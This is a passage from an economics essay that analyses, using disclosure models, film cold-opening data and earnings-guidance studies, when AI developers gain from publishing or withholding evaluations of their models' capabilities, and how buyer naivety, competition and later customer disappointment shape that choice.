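The unlabelled dressings still varied a lot in fat content, and Mathios found that the fattiest lost a significant share of their sales once they had to carry labels. The drop alone does not show that shoppers had been underestimating the fat in unlabelled dressings on average, so it is weaker evidence of naivety than the missing labels are. Shoppers who were right on average would still have underestimated the fat in the fattiest dressings and overestimated it in the leanest, and labels would have corrected both mistakes.

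The clearest case of sellers profiting by withholding information comes from film. Studios sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens, a practice called cold opening. In a study of 1,303 widely released films, *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found that cold openings were associated with 10% to 30% more box-office revenue in the United States. Fans also tended to be disappointed by these films, as one would expect if some of the audience had not taken the missing reviews as a warning. In a companion paper, the researchers note that films opened this way tend to be worse than average.

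Studios choose which films to open cold, so those films might have earned more anyway, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, based on 856 films, has a result that makes this selection less likely to be the full explanation. Cold openings raised domestic revenue by 15% but had no significant effect on foreign revenue or DVD sales. If studios had simply picked films with wide appeal, foreign revenue and DVD sales should have been higher too. By the time a film reaches other countries or comes out on DVD, critics have usually reviewed it, so the studio's decision to withhold it from them before release no longer hides much.

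Studios opened only 7% of those films cold, which is surprisingly few if silence pays so well. The draft's explanation is that studios overestimate how sophisticated audiences are. In the laboratory, by contrast, senders judged receivers accurately. The difference matters for the threshold formula because a developer's choice depends on the bias it thinks buyers have, so overestimation has no effect on disclosure until developers notice it. Suppose buyers add 20 points to silent developers, but developers believe buyers are unbiased. With a disclosure cost of 5, every developer above 10 publishes. A developer at 20 ends up with 15, although it would have had 25 by staying silent.

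An AI model is a bit like a film in that outsiders can judge it as soon as it is released. A developer that leaves out a weak benchmark score may benefit only until someone else runs the benchmark. It could benefit from silence for much longer when outsiders cannot run the test, for example because the test requires access to the model's training data or to a version without safeguards.

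## Why random errors among buyers can increase disclosure

*Information Disclosure under Competition in Sharing Systems* (Ningning Ding, Fang and Huang, 2023) concludes that buyers' "estimation biases" encourage sellers to disclose. These biases are random errors that average to zero, so buyers as a group do not overestimate. The errors encourage disclosure through their effect on price competition between sellers. In the same model, an upward bias makes disclosure less attractive, just as it made fewer developers publish when each had a market to itself.

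### A market with two sellers

The researchers had in mind sharing systems such as Airbnb and TaskRabbit, where people rent out spare rooms or sell their spare time. In the basic version, two sellers compete for one buyer. Each has a product of quality Q, which the buyer cannot see, and chooses a price p and a share α of its information to disclose. A seller of network access who could post five facts about the connection and posts two has an α of 0.4. The buyer's payoff from choosing a seller is

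αQ + (1 − α)(Q0 + ε) − p

Each buyer sees the true quality of the disclosed part and guesses the quality of the rest as Q0 + ε. Q0 is the average buyer's belief about undisclosed quality, and ε is the individual buyer's error, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −e and e. A larger e means buyers disagree more, while an upward bias would mean a higher Q0. Buyers keep the same Q0 regardless of who stays silent, so in effect they are all naive.

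Disclosure costs a seller αc, whether or not the product sells. For someone renting out a home, this cost is mostly a loss of privacy. In the first stage of the game, the sellers decide how much to disclose and what to charge, knowing each other's quality and costs but not the buyer's error. In the second stage, the buyer picks the better offer.

If its rival discloses nothing, a seller that publishes half a report gets half the benefit of a full report at half the cost. In equilibrium, each seller therefore discloses everything or nothing.

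If neither discloses, the buyer makes the same guess about both, and only price separates the two offers. The sellers undercut each other until both charge zero and earn nothing, which is Proposition 2. (Production costs nothing in this model, so zero is the competitive price.)

If both sellers disclose, the buyer knows the quality of both products. The better seller can then undercut the worse one and still make money, so the worse seller pays for disclosure and sells nothing. It would have done better not to disclose. Both sellers fully disclosing is therefore never an equilibrium, even when both have good products and low costs (Proposition 1).

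If only one discloses, the buyer compares a known quality with a guess. Buyers who guess low about the silent seller prefer the product they can see, and buyers who guess high prefer the silent seller's. Each seller then has some customers whom its rival cannot easily win over, so neither has to cut its price to zero. When the discloser's quality is within 3e of Q0, the equilibrium prices are

discloser: e + (Q − Q0)/3

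silent seller: e − (Q − Q0)/3

If Q is higher than that, the discloser charges Q − Q0 − e and sells to every buyer, while the silent seller earns nothing. A seller whose quality is more than 3e below Q0 never discloses, even if disclosure is free.

Proposition 3 compares this market with one in which buyers make no errors (e is zero). With errors, a seller whose quality is below Q0 may disclose, a silent seller may make a profit, and both sellers may make a profit at the same time. None of these can happen when e is zero. This comparison is the main support for the claim that estimation biases encourage disclosure.

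In several other models, competition also discourages disclosure. Board (2009), in *Competition and Disclosure*, showed that pressure from rivals can stop unravelling even when disclosure is free, and may leave only high-quality firms disclosing. Levin, Peck and Ye (2009), in *Quality Disclosure and Competition*, found that two sellers can be expected to disclose more as a cartel than as competitors, and in *Voluntary Quality Disclosure and Market Interaction* competing firms reveal less than a monopolist would. One reason, given by Hotz and Xiao (2006), is that better information can make buyers more sensitive to price, which forces firms to charge less. In the sharing model, random errors relieve some of this pressure on prices. A developer with no rivals faces no price competition, so it would not gain from disclosure in this way.

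### What a report is worth

The equilibrium prices give the most that a seller would pay to disclose against a silent rival. A buyer chooses the discloser if their guess about the silent seller is below Q0 + (Q − Q0)/3. Since the guesses cover a range of 2e evenly, the discloser's chance of a sale works out as its price divided by 2e. Multiplying that by the price gives its expected income:

(Q − Q0 + 3e)² / (18e)

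A developer that stays silent would earn nothing, because its rival is silent too. Everything it would earn by disclosing is therefore a gain, and it discloses if the cost is lower than that gain.

Suppose a seller discloses a quality of 9 when Q0 is 10 and e is 2, so buyers' guesses about its silent rival's quality run from 8 to 12. The discloser charges 1.67 and the rival charges 2.33. The discloser attracts 42% of buyers, for an expected income of 0.69. If e rises to 3, the guesses run from 7 to 13 and both sellers can charge 1 more. The discloser's share rises to 44% and its expected income to 1.19, so it would now pay for a report costing 1, which it would have refused when e was 2.

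If e stays at 2 but Q0 rises to 12, buyers expect 2 points more from any silent seller. The discloser can then charge only 1, sells to a quarter of buyers and earns 0.25. The extra disagreement raised the report's value by about 70%, and the upward bias then cut that value by nearly two thirds.

The table repeats the calculation for two better sellers.

| Seller's quality | Starting point (Q0 = 10, e = 2) | More disagreement (Q0 = 10, e = 3) | Upward bias (Q0 = 12, e = 2) |
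|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 3.36 | 3.63 | 2.25 |
| 20 | 8.00 | 7.00 | 6.00 |

More disagreement hurts the seller at 20. This seller can win every buyer, but only at a price low enough to attract the one with the highest opinion of its rival, and that price falls as e grows. With no errors, the seller would gain 10 from disclosing, so random errors reduce the incentive to publish for the best products. The upward bias reduces that incentive for all three sellers.

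The seller that discloses can also earn less than its rival. In the first example, the seller with a quality of 9 earns 0.69 before paying for its report, while its silent rival earns 1.36. If both sellers have a quality of 9 and a report costs 0.5, either one publishing alone is an equilibrium, and each would prefer that the other publish. The researchers find such pairs of equilibria when the sellers are fairly similar in quality and cost. They don't model how the sellers settle which one publishes, and in practice both might wait.

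### One guess for every silent seller

These results depend heavily on the assumption that each buyer makes the same error about every silent seller, so someone who overrates one by 2 points also overrates the other by 2. Two silent sellers therefore look identical and have to compete on price. If buyers misjudged each seller separately, silent sellers would already look different, and neither would need to publish a report to stand out.

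In *Equilibrium with product differentiation* (1984), Perloff and Salop analysed markets where buyers make separate errors, which they called spurious product differentiation. In one of their examples, somebody takes one brand of aspirin for a mild headache and another for a severe one, and wrongly concludes that the first brand is better. A person who gives one chatbot an easy question and another a hard one could make the same mistake. A customer's preference for a brand affects pricing in the same way whether or not it is well founded.

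Their price formula for two sellers can be applied to the sharing model. If each buyer's errors about the two silent sellers are independent, and each falls evenly between −e and e, both sellers charge e, sell to half the buyers and earn e/2. A seller of exactly average quality would also earn e/2 if it disclosed, so it has nothing to gain even from a free report. The seller at 9 would see its income fall from 1 to 0.69. For any seller within 3e of Q0, the gain from disclosing becomes

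(Q − Q0)/3 + (Q − Q0)² / (18e)

Only the second term contains e, and it shrinks as e grows, so more disagreement slightly weakens the case for publishing. This is the reverse of the 2023 result. A higher Q0 also still weakens the case for publishing.

Errors that vary randomly from buyer to buyer may even give firms a reason to confuse people. *Competition and Consumer Confusion* (Laibson and Gabaix, 2004) showed that when buyers evaluate products with random error, competition does little to lower prices. With normally distributed errors, the markup with a million firms is still a third of the markup with ten. Firms that can choose how confusing to make their products make them more confusing than necessary, and those with the lowest quality and highest costs make theirs the most confusing. A developer in such a market would rather make its products hard to compare than publish a clear comparison.

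Laboratory evidence gives some support to the idea that buyers make separate errors. In Shapiro and Vu's *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025), 152 students in Vietnam played a market game in which two sellers with products of random quality competed for two buyers. When sellers could not prove quality, theory predicted zero profit, as in Proposition 2, but the sellers made money. Shapiro and Vu suggest that buyers held different beliefs about the products, which weakened price competition. Another possible explanation is that pairs of sellers in laboratories are slow to compete prices down, as earlier experiments had found, and prices did fall over the rounds.

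In other sessions, sellers could buy an accurate certificate of quality and show it to buyers. They earned more than sellers who had no certificates available, but less once the certificate fees were deducted. Shapiro and Vu also tried an unreliable certificate, which gave the true quality 50% to 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Sellers made more profit with unreliable certificates than with accurate ones. When every product had a quality between 80 and 100, average profits were 64 with unreliable certificates and 46 with accurate ones.

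An unreliable certificate can make two nearly identical products look different, so neither seller has to match the other's price. Benchmarks that rank similar AI models partly by luck could have the same effect. In the sharing model, a full report removes every error, so sellers have to stay silent to keep buyers uncertain. But real developers may be able to publish a lot and still leave buyers disagreeing about which AI model is better.

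### More than two sellers

Ningning Ding, Fang and Huang (2023) also analysed markets with many sellers, each able to serve every buyer. At most one of them discloses, because a second discloser would pay for its report and then lose every customer to the better offer. All the silent sellers look the same to any given buyer, so they compete their prices down to zero. The most that a lone discloser will pay for its report is then

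(Q − Q0 + e)² / (8e)

as long as Q is below Q0 + 3e. Above that, the limit is Q − Q0 − e, as it was with two sellers.

The effect of disagreement depends on quality differently when there are several silent sellers instead of one. With Q0 at 10, raising e from 2 to 3 lowers the limit for a seller at 15 from 3.06 to 2.67, whereas with one silent rival the same change raised it from 3.36 to 3.63. A single silent rival faces no competition for the most optimistic buyers and raises its price as they grow more optimistic, which lets the discloser charge more too. Several silent sellers compete for those buyers and keep charging zero, so the discloser at 15 loses many of them and its market share falls from 88% to 67%.

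The published theorem seems to contain an error. It says the formula applies to qualities from Q0 + e to Q0 + 3e, but the formula implies that the range starts at Q0 − e. With Q0 at 10 and e at 2, the printed range excludes every seller below 12. Yet a seller at 10 could charge 1, win the quarter of buyers who guess below 9, and earn 0.25, so it would disclose if a report cost less than that. In the researchers' simulation, which uses the same values, only sellers at 12 or above can disclose. This result fits both ranges because the lowest disclosure cost in the simulation is 1, and under the formula a seller needs a quality of at least 12 to earn that much.

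The correction affects whether random errors encourage disclosure. Throughout the printed range, a larger e lowers the most a seller will pay to disclose. The corrected range adds sellers within e of the average, and for them a larger e raises that limit. If e rises from 2 to 3, a seller with quality 9 will pay up to 0.17 instead of 0.06. But these sellers will seldom be the ones to disclose. A lone discloser's quality must be at least as high as every rival's quality minus that rival's disclosure cost. Otherwise a better seller would publish too and take the market. In a crowded market, the discloser is therefore likely to be near the top, where a larger e discourages disclosure. If the best seller has quality 15 and a report costs 3, it publishes when e is 2 but not when e is 3. Raising Q0 to 12 while e stays at 2 would have a larger effect, cutting the most that seller will pay from 3.06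 to 1.56.

### When sellers can run out

The researchers also found that sellers disclose more when each can serve only a few customers. A seller with unlimited capacity and the best disclosed offer takes the whole market. If it can serve only one buyer, everyone else has to go elsewhere, which gives other sellers a reason to disclose their offers.

The simulation has 200 sellers and 32 buyers. If each seller can serve any number of buyers, only one seller discloses. If each can serve eight, four disclose, which is just enough to supply everyone. If each can serve only one, 32 disclose. The quality a seller needs in order to disclose also falls across these three cases, from 19 to 17 to 12 on a scale from 1 to 20.

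AI developers do run short of capacity. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic was struggling to get enough computing power from cloud providers. If a leading developer has to turn customers away while others have room, the others gain more from proving what their models can do. But the capacity result assumes that sellers together can serve more buyers than there are. If every developer is short of chips, they have little need to compete for customers, and each is in roughly the same position as the lone developer, for whom an upward bias in buyers' estimates makes not disclosing more attractive.

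### How well the model fits AI

Some of the model's assumptions fit AI quite well. Developers know a lot about each other's quality, since they can test any product a rival sells. They pay for evaluations and reports whether or not these bring in customers. Buyers also disagree widely about what AI can do, as the gap between the views of Anthropic's staff and those of the general public suggests.

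The difference between the two-seller and many-seller results matters because the AI market has become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of language model prices, reports that the standard index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, equivalent to going from about two firms of equal size to about five. Disagreement among buyers may therefore have gone from encouraging disclosure to discouraging the best developers from publishing.

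Price competition is harder to judge. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, and that competition has been driving the decline since May 2024. Prices of the most advanced models have not fallen steadily. *State of AI* (2026) analyses usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models, and finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. This probably understates how much customers care about price, because the more expensive models are often better. Still, the market seems far from one in which the slightest price cut wins every buyer.

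Developers also compete on more than price and a single measure of quality. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) adds speed and the difficulty of switching to a rival, which can grow even as prices fall. A customer who has built software around one developer's model will not leave just because a rival has published a slightly better score. Two developers that disclose nothing can both make money if their customers are unlikely to switch, so neither needs to publish a report to escape a price war.

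Proposition 1 fits AI worst. In the model, two sellers would never both disclose, but Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long system cards. Law and public promises explain some of this. Another likely reason is that buyers who know everything about two language models may still prefer different ones, for example because one is better at coding and the other at writing. Disclosure then helps each developer find the customers who suit it, and need not lead to the price war that the theoretical model predicts.

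The assumption that buyers make a single guess about all silent sellers is probably most realistic for developers they have barely heard of. A company choosing between two new, cheap models may have only its general opinion of cheap AI to judge them both by. A developer whose model is slightly worse than buyers expect could then still gain by publishing a report while the other stays silent. Once buyers have tried both models, they will have a separate opinion of each, and most of that advantage will be gone.

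## Whether competitors correct buyers' mistakes

A developer that profits when buyers overestimate its model has little reason to correct them, but its competitors might do so. They want its customers, and they can test its model as soon as it goes on sale. If competitors reliably published whatever the developer left out, it would matter much less whether buyers knew how to interpret the developer's silence.

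### When rivals bring out the facts

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. Suppose a company is choosing between coding agents from developers A and B, and believes that A's agent can complete 80% of the company's tasks. B gains by publishing the true figure if it is 60%, and A gains by publishing it if it is 90%. Either way, one of the developers wants the company to know the truth, so the company learns it even if it draws no conclusions from a developer's silence.

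As the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, competition between sellers reveals the truth only if some informed party wants it known, whatever it turns out to be. Milgrom and Roberts found that when buyers are unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough, but it works if the sellers' interests are sufficiently opposed. Sophisticated buyers who know what the sellers want may not need competition, since they can get the truth from a single seller by assuming that anything it withholds is unfavourable to it.

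The facts must also be verifiable. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) compares cases in which two well-informed parties with different aims report to a decision-maker. If neither can misreport, at least one reveals the truth in every situation, and the decision-maker does as well as if fully informed. The decision-maker does worse if misreporting has little downside for the parties.

Outsiders can only partly check claims about a rival's AI model. They can rerun a public benchmark, but a developer may have put little effort into elicitation when it tested a rival's agent, and buyers know that it would like the rival's score to be low. Using the rival's own published scores, as Anthropic often does in its comparisons, avoids this problem, but those scores are unlikely to include results the rival wanted to hide.

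Ispano and Schwardmann point out another limit of Milgrom and Roberts's main model, in which nobody sets prices and everyone receiving the information is equally naive. Once sellers set prices, a rival who can prove the truth may still lose money by telling it.

### When an informed buyer is worth less

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains one way this can happen. In its example, a room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests compare only room prices, then spend another $20 on extras such as parking and room service, which are assumed for simplicity to cost Hilton nothing. Competition therefore pushes the room price down to $80.

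A rival called Transparent charges $100, includes the extras, and warns everyone about Hilton's extra charges. But a warned guest can still book Hilton's $80 room and avoid the extras by bringing a mobile phone and taking taxis. If that inconvenience is equivalent to a $10 expense, Hilton costs the guest $90 in total, still less than Transparent's $100. The warning saves guests money and reduces Hilton's revenue, but it wins Transparent no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

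The argument works only if there are enough unaware guests to subsidize the cheap rooms. If a share α of guests are unaware, Hilton earns an average of 20α per guest from extras and charges 100 − 20α for a room. For an informed guest, the room price plus the inconvenience of avoiding the extras, valued at 10, comes to 110 − 20α, so the guest prefers Hilton only if α is above one half. In the general model, the threshold is the cost of avoiding the extras divided by the most a firm can charge for them. When the share of unaware buyers is below this threshold, there is an equilibrium in which firms openly advertise the price of extras.

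An AI developer that charges by the token could be in Hilton's position. Customers who overrate its agent will give it tasks it cannot do and pay for the failed attempts, and competition may force the developer to use that income to lower token prices. A rival that explained which tasks the agent cannot do would teach those customers to keep the cheap agent and use it more carefully.

This argument holds only if customers, once warned, can easily avoid the tasks the agent can't do. That may be difficult, since people in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. The argument also assumes that the rival's agent fails at the same tasks. If the rival's agent could do them, warning customers would bring the rival business.

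### A flaw that every product shares

*Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) studies firms whose products all carry the same hidden charge. Buyers overlook the charge unless a firm reveals it, and then they learn that every product carries it. Exposing competitors is therefore risky, because a firm that does so also reveals its own charge.

Suppose two developers sell identical agents that cost 30 per customer to run. Each charges a visible price of 20 and later collects 40 for failed attempts that customers did not expect to pay for. The visible price cannot go lower, perhaps because a cheaper offer would attract people who use the agent without paying the later charges. Each developer makes a profit of 30 on each of its customers and serves half the market, so its profit is 15 per customer when averaged over the whole market.

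If the agent is really worth 40 to customers, a developer that reveals the charges can ask for at most 40 in total. It would win the whole market and earn 10 per customer, which is less than the 15 it earns by staying silent, so both developers stay silent. With four equal developers, silence earns each only 7.5, so one of them will reveal the charges. In this case, competition corrects the mistake if there are enough developers.

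If the agent is worth only 25, no developer will explain the charges to customers, however many developers compete. Customers who understood the charges would not pay the 30 it costs to run the agent, so a developer who explained them would earn nothing. The paper's most troubling result is that firms can hide a flaw most reliably when the product is worth less than it costs to provide.

Informed customers encourage disclosure only when the product is worth its cost. They refuse to pay the full price of 60, so the developers have fewer people to overcharge. With two developers and an agent worth 40, silence is no longer the more profitable choice once more than a third of customers are informed. With an agent worth 25, the informed customers don't buy, and both developers keep selling to the rest.

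Heidhues and colleagues also considered buyers who misjudge what the product is worth. Overestimation never makes firms more likely to reveal the truth. A developer that reveals everything can charge only what its agent is really worth, however highly buyers rated it before. Overestimation can also create a market for a product that no informed person would buy.

If buyers instead undervalue the product by at least as much as the hidden charge, some firm always reveals the truth. For example, customers may not have heard of a useful feature that they would pay extra for, so learning about the feature and its price together does not put them off. Competition therefore seems to correct pessimism better than optimism, which matches the earlier case of a single developer deciding whether to pay for a test.

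Even when a better product exists, a firm profits from exposing the worse one only if it has some advantage in supplying the better one. If rivals sell the better product at cost, a firm without such an advantage earns nothing from the customers it informs. In the market with four developers, where staying silent earns a developer 7.5, a developer that could supply a better agent for 10 less than anyone else would reveal the charges, but one with an advantage of 5 would not unless it sold little of the worse agent.

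Heidhues and colleagues see this pattern in mutual funds, where investors often overlook annual fees. They take the common but disputed view that most actively managed funds serve investors worse than cheap funds that track an index. Vanguard, best known for index funds, has tried for decades to explain the difference. But its margins are low, so it earns little from each new customer. In 1999 it managed $442 billion and spent $8 million on advertising, about as much as a fund a hundredth its size. Meanwhile, the number of active funds in the United States rose from 426 in 1975 to 7,223 in 2012.

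*Obfuscation in Competitive Markets* (Fehr and Wu, 2025) provides more direct evidence by comparing markets where sellers could make their products hard to evaluate with markets where they could not. Prices quickly fell to cost in the markets without obfuscation. In the others, even the best-priced product sold above cost, and buyers often chose inferior products. This suggests that competition will not always clear up buyers' confusion, although creating confusion is different from leaving it uncorrected.

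### One good model and one worthless one

In the hotel and hidden-charge examples, the firms all sell much the same thing. Ispano and Schwardmann asked what happens when one firm may be better than the other. Suppose two developers each have a model that is worth 1 to every buyer with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. A developer can prove its own model's quality for free but cannot prove its rival's. If a developer stays silent, sophisticated buyers assume its model is worthless, while naive buyers value it at the average, 0.6.

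The developer of a good model always discloses and the developer of a worthless one never does, whatever the share of naive buyers. Naivety therefore affects only what people pay and which model they choose.

If 70% of buyers are naive, the better developer has two sensible options. It can charge 1 and sell only to the sophisticated 30%, which earns 0.3 per buyer in the market, or charge 0.4 and sell to everyone, which earns 0.4. Naive buyers accept the lower price because they expect to gain 0.6 from the good model, the same as from getting the silent rival's model for free. The better developer therefore charges 0.4, and nobody buys the rival's worthless model.

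If only 30% of buyers are naive, the better developer earns 0.7 by selling to sophisticated buyers at the full price, so it no longer wants to cut its price to 0.4. The other developer can then charge naive buyers for a worthless model. No pair of fixed prices is stable, because one developer could always earn more by changing its price, so both vary their prices unpredictably. The better developer charges between 0.7 and 1, and the other between 0.3 and 0.6.

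The formulas in the paper give the following averages. A buyer's gain is the true value of the model minus the price.

| Share of buyers who are naive | Better developer's price | Naive buyers who choose the worthless model | Sophisticated buyer's gain | Naive buyer's gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | – | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.91 | 72% | 0.09 | −0.24 | −0.01 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

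Naive buyers can lower the price that other buyers pay. They think well of a developer that stays silent about its AI's capabilities, so a developer with a better product has to lower its price to win their business. If there are few naive buyers, the better developer can ignore them and keep its price higher.

Naivety has no effect on who discloses here partly because quality has only two levels. There is no middling developer that could gain by passing for average, as there was when capability ranged from 0 to 100. Free disclosure matters too. Suppose a report cost 0.5. With 30% of buyers naive, the better developer would still publish, since it earns 0.7 by doing so. With 70% naive it would earn only 0.4 and could not recover the cost. Buyers who overrate a silent rival therefore reduce what a good developer can earn by proving its quality. (Random estimation errors can raise that reward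 by softening price competition, but these naive buyers all make the same mistake.)

### Which mistakes a rival would expose

Ispano and Schwardmann note that the better developer would always gain from comparative advertising that taught naive buyers the truth about its rival. It earns 0.4 when 70% of buyers are naive, 0.7 when 30% are, and 1 when none are.

If both models are worthless, neither developer would gain by announcing it. Naive buyers overrate both models by 0.6, but because they see no difference between them, competition pushes both prices down to zero. Buyers therefore waste no money, though they still overrate the models.

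So a rival has a reason to correct buyers who do not realise that its model is better, but usually not buyers who overrate all models equally. Many of the mistakes researchers have found among AI users seem to be of the second kind. The overconfidence that Steyvers and colleagues found extended to models from two companies, and using any chatbot takes time for prompts and replies, which people forget to count. A developer that advertised either problem would give customers a reason to buy less AI, including its own.

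Benchmark comparisons do not necessarily correct buyers' overestimates. If buyers overrate two coding agents by 20 points each and then learn that one scores 5 points higher than the other, they may switch to the better agent and still overrate it by 20 points.

A small developer in a crowded market may, however, expose a shared flaw if its product is worth buying despite the flaw, as the hidden-charge example showed. Firms outside the industry, such as agencies that sell human translation, may also have a reason to tell buyers about AI's flaws. And a developer that fixes a common flaw in its own model has a strong reason to tell buyers that other models still have it. But it would have to prove the fix, and buyers who had not known about the flaw might become more wary of AI in general.

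### Why partial education can hurt buyers

If competitors will not correct a mistake, a government or consumer group might try to, by teaching buyers to distrust developers that don't disclose, requiring every developer to disclose, or publishing test results itself. Each of these would probably reach only some of the naive buyers, since many people will not read a report even if it is mandatory.

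If a campaign cuts the naive share from 70% to 30%, the better developer's average price rises from 0.40 to 0.91, according to the table. Buyers who have learned to distrust silence now always choose the good model, but their gain falls from 0.60 to 0.09. Those who are still naive go from gaining 0.60 to losing 0.24. Only the developers benefit. The better one's income rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and the worse one's rises from 0 to 0.09.

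Educating everyone would stop people from buying the worthless model, but the better developer could then charge 1, leaving buyers with no gain. By the paper's formulas, complete education makes buyers as a group better off only if fewer than about 31% were initially naive. This problem doesn't arise with a single seller, because naive buyers were not holding down anyone else's price.

Making naive buyers less wrong can be better than reducing their number. Suppose 30% of buyers are naive and a campaign lowers their estimate of a silent developer's model from 0.6 to 0.3. The better developer can now win everyone by charging 0.7, which earns it as much as selling only to sophisticated buyers at 1. Every buyer gains 0.3. Lowering the estimate to zero would raise the price to 1 and eliminate this gain.

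These results depend on there being exactly one good developer. If a second entered, the two would compete and nobody would buy the worthless model. The worst outcomes are therefore less likely for general chatbots, where several developers have good products, than for a specialised tool with one good supplier. A second worthless model could make matters worse, because naive buyers might then always choose one of the worthless models.

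In an extension of the model, developers decide whether to pay for high quality, and partial education can reduce this investment by making worthless products more profitable. Complete education always increases the total of developers' profits and buyers' gains. Ispano and Schwardmann therefore advise governments that choose these policies to carry them out thoroughly.

Sellers may prefer to educate only some buyers. With average quality at 0.6, the developer of a worthless model earns most when 30% of buyers are naive, so it would support a campaign that reduced the share to that level and oppose one that went further. Ispano and Schwardmann warn policymakers about industry representatives who accept mandatory disclosure but want to limit how noticeable or informative it is. Some industries have opposed mandatory disclosure outright. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006)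 mentions opposition from used-car dealers, from hospitals, and from Los Angeles restaurants that did not want to display hygiene grades.

Ispano and Schwardmann also advise against basing policy only on evidence that buyers are mistaken. With 70% of buyers naive, a survey would find widespread overestimation of the silent developer, yet everyone would be buying the good model at a low price. They suggest a field experiment that gives accurate information to a few buyers, too few for sellers to change their prices, and records whether those buyers choose differently. For AI, this would mean telling some customers how a model really performs and recording what they buy. Surveys and laboratory studies of trust in chatbots' answers cannot show whether purchases would change, because they measure only what people believe.

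## When later disappointment makes firms correct expectations

The disclosure threshold for a single developer rose with buyers' bias because a developer that stayed silent collected the inflated price and faced no consequences later. In practice, customers use the model, discover what it can't do, and may cancel or sue. If these consequences hurt the developer enough, greater overestimation leads it to disclose more instead of less.

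### How costly disappointment has to be

Suppose a model has a capability of q, but buyers would believe a silent developer's model has a higher capability, m. Silence earns m at first and later costs L for each point by which the model falls short. A report costs c and earns q. The developer should publish when q − c is more than m − L(m − q), which simplifies to

(L − 1)(m − q) > c

If q is 60 and c is 5, the developer keeps 55 by publishing. With m at 80 and L at 1.2, it would earn 80 by staying silent and later lose 24, leaving 56, so it stays silent. With L at 1.5, it would lose 30 and keep only 50, so it publishes. The table adds a case in which buyers' beliefs are less accurate.

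| Cost of each point of disappointment (L) | Payoff from silence if buyers expect 80 | Payoff from silence if buyers expect 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 68 |
| 1.2 | 56 | 52 |
| 1.5 | 50 | 40 |

A larger overestimate makes silence more profitable when L is below 1 and less profitable when L is above 1. When L is 1.2, the extra 20 points are enough to make the developer publish.

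Lost renewals could easily produce values of L in this range. Suppose a well-informed customer would pay 60 this year and 60 next year. An overoptimistic customer pays 80 this year, then either renews at 60 or leaves annoyed. If 40% of these overoptimistic customers leave, the developer loses an average of 24 per customer in renewals, so L is 1.2. If half leave, L is 1.5.

The condition also changes which developers disclose. Suppose naive buyers expect 80 from every silent developer, L is 1.5, and a model that beats expectations causes no later loss. Developers above 85 publish to show they are better than buyers think, and developers below 70 publish to avoid disappointing buyers later. Those in between stay silent. Without the later loss from disappointment, only developers above 85 would publish.

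But disappointment costs the developer nothing if customers never notice it. If each point costs 1.5 but only two customers in three notice, L falls to 1, and no overestimate is large enough to make the developer publish. The software developers in METR's early trial never noticed that AI had slowed them down, so they had no reason to cancel anything. Delay also weakens the incentive to correct expectations, because a sales manager who earns a bonus on this quarter's contracts may have changed jobs by the time customers decide whether to renew.

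### Companies with optimistic investors

The stock market is a good place to test this because researchers can measure investors' optimism and see what each company chose to disclose. Many companies publish forecasts of their own earnings, known as guidance. A forecast below what investors expect usually lowers the share price at once, while a company that stays silent postpones the fall until it reports its results.

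Managers seem to prefer optimistic investors. Bergman and Roychowdhury (2008), in *Investor Sentiment and Corporate Disclosure*, measured optimism with the University of Michigan's survey of consumer confidence. Managers issued more long-range forecasts and raised expectations when confidence was low, and issued fewer forecasts when it was high. The pattern held after controlling for professional analysts' pessimism, which suggests that managers had investors in general in mind.

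NYCU's *The Relation Between Investor Sentiment and Firm Disclosure Policies*, a review of that paper, explains that long-range forecasts were those made at least 90 days ahead, and that the findings for shorter-range forecasts were mixed. The disappointment condition plausibly explains the mixed findings. If a company will report its financial results in three weeks, silence supports the share price only until then, but shareholders can still sue when the price falls.

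Consumer confidence follows the economy, so managers might forecast less in good times for reasons unrelated to investors' mistakes. Berkovitch (2021), in *Does equity underpricing affect voluntary disclosure?*, avoided this problem by studying companies whose shares fell because mutual funds facing withdrawals had to sell them. These sales have little to do with the company itself. In 199,349 quarterly observations from 1992 to 2017, companies responded to these falls with more forecasts and more voluntary filings, and the filings had a more positive tone. The forecasts were no more specific than before. This is fairly good evidence that underestimation increases disclosure. Berkovitch did not study overpricing, and noted in a footnote that it is unclear why managers would want to correct it.

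Some managers do correct inflated expectations. For *The Party's Over*, Seybert and Yang (2012) examined 31,360 forecasts that 3,883 companies issued between 1996 and 2006. They compared companies that are hard to value, such as young, small or volatile ones, with companies that are easier to value. Optimistic investors tend to overprice the hard-to-value companies. The table shows how much worse those companies' shares did for each step up a ten-step scale of consumer confidence.

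| Period | Relative return per step of optimism |
|---|---|
| Three days around a forecast | −0.30% |
| Other 18 trading days of the same month | −0.08% |
| Whole months without a forecast | −0.16% |

Most of the correction therefore came within a day of the company's own forecast. The correction was also larger in months with guidance than in months without, so the forecasts added to the fall in share prices and didn't only change its timing. However, the companies that issued forecasts may have had the most optimism to correct, and shares in the other companies might not have fallen as far if they had issued forecasts too. Some optimism also remained after guidance, since shares in small, volatile and loss-making companies still tended to fall again when the companies announced their actual earnings.

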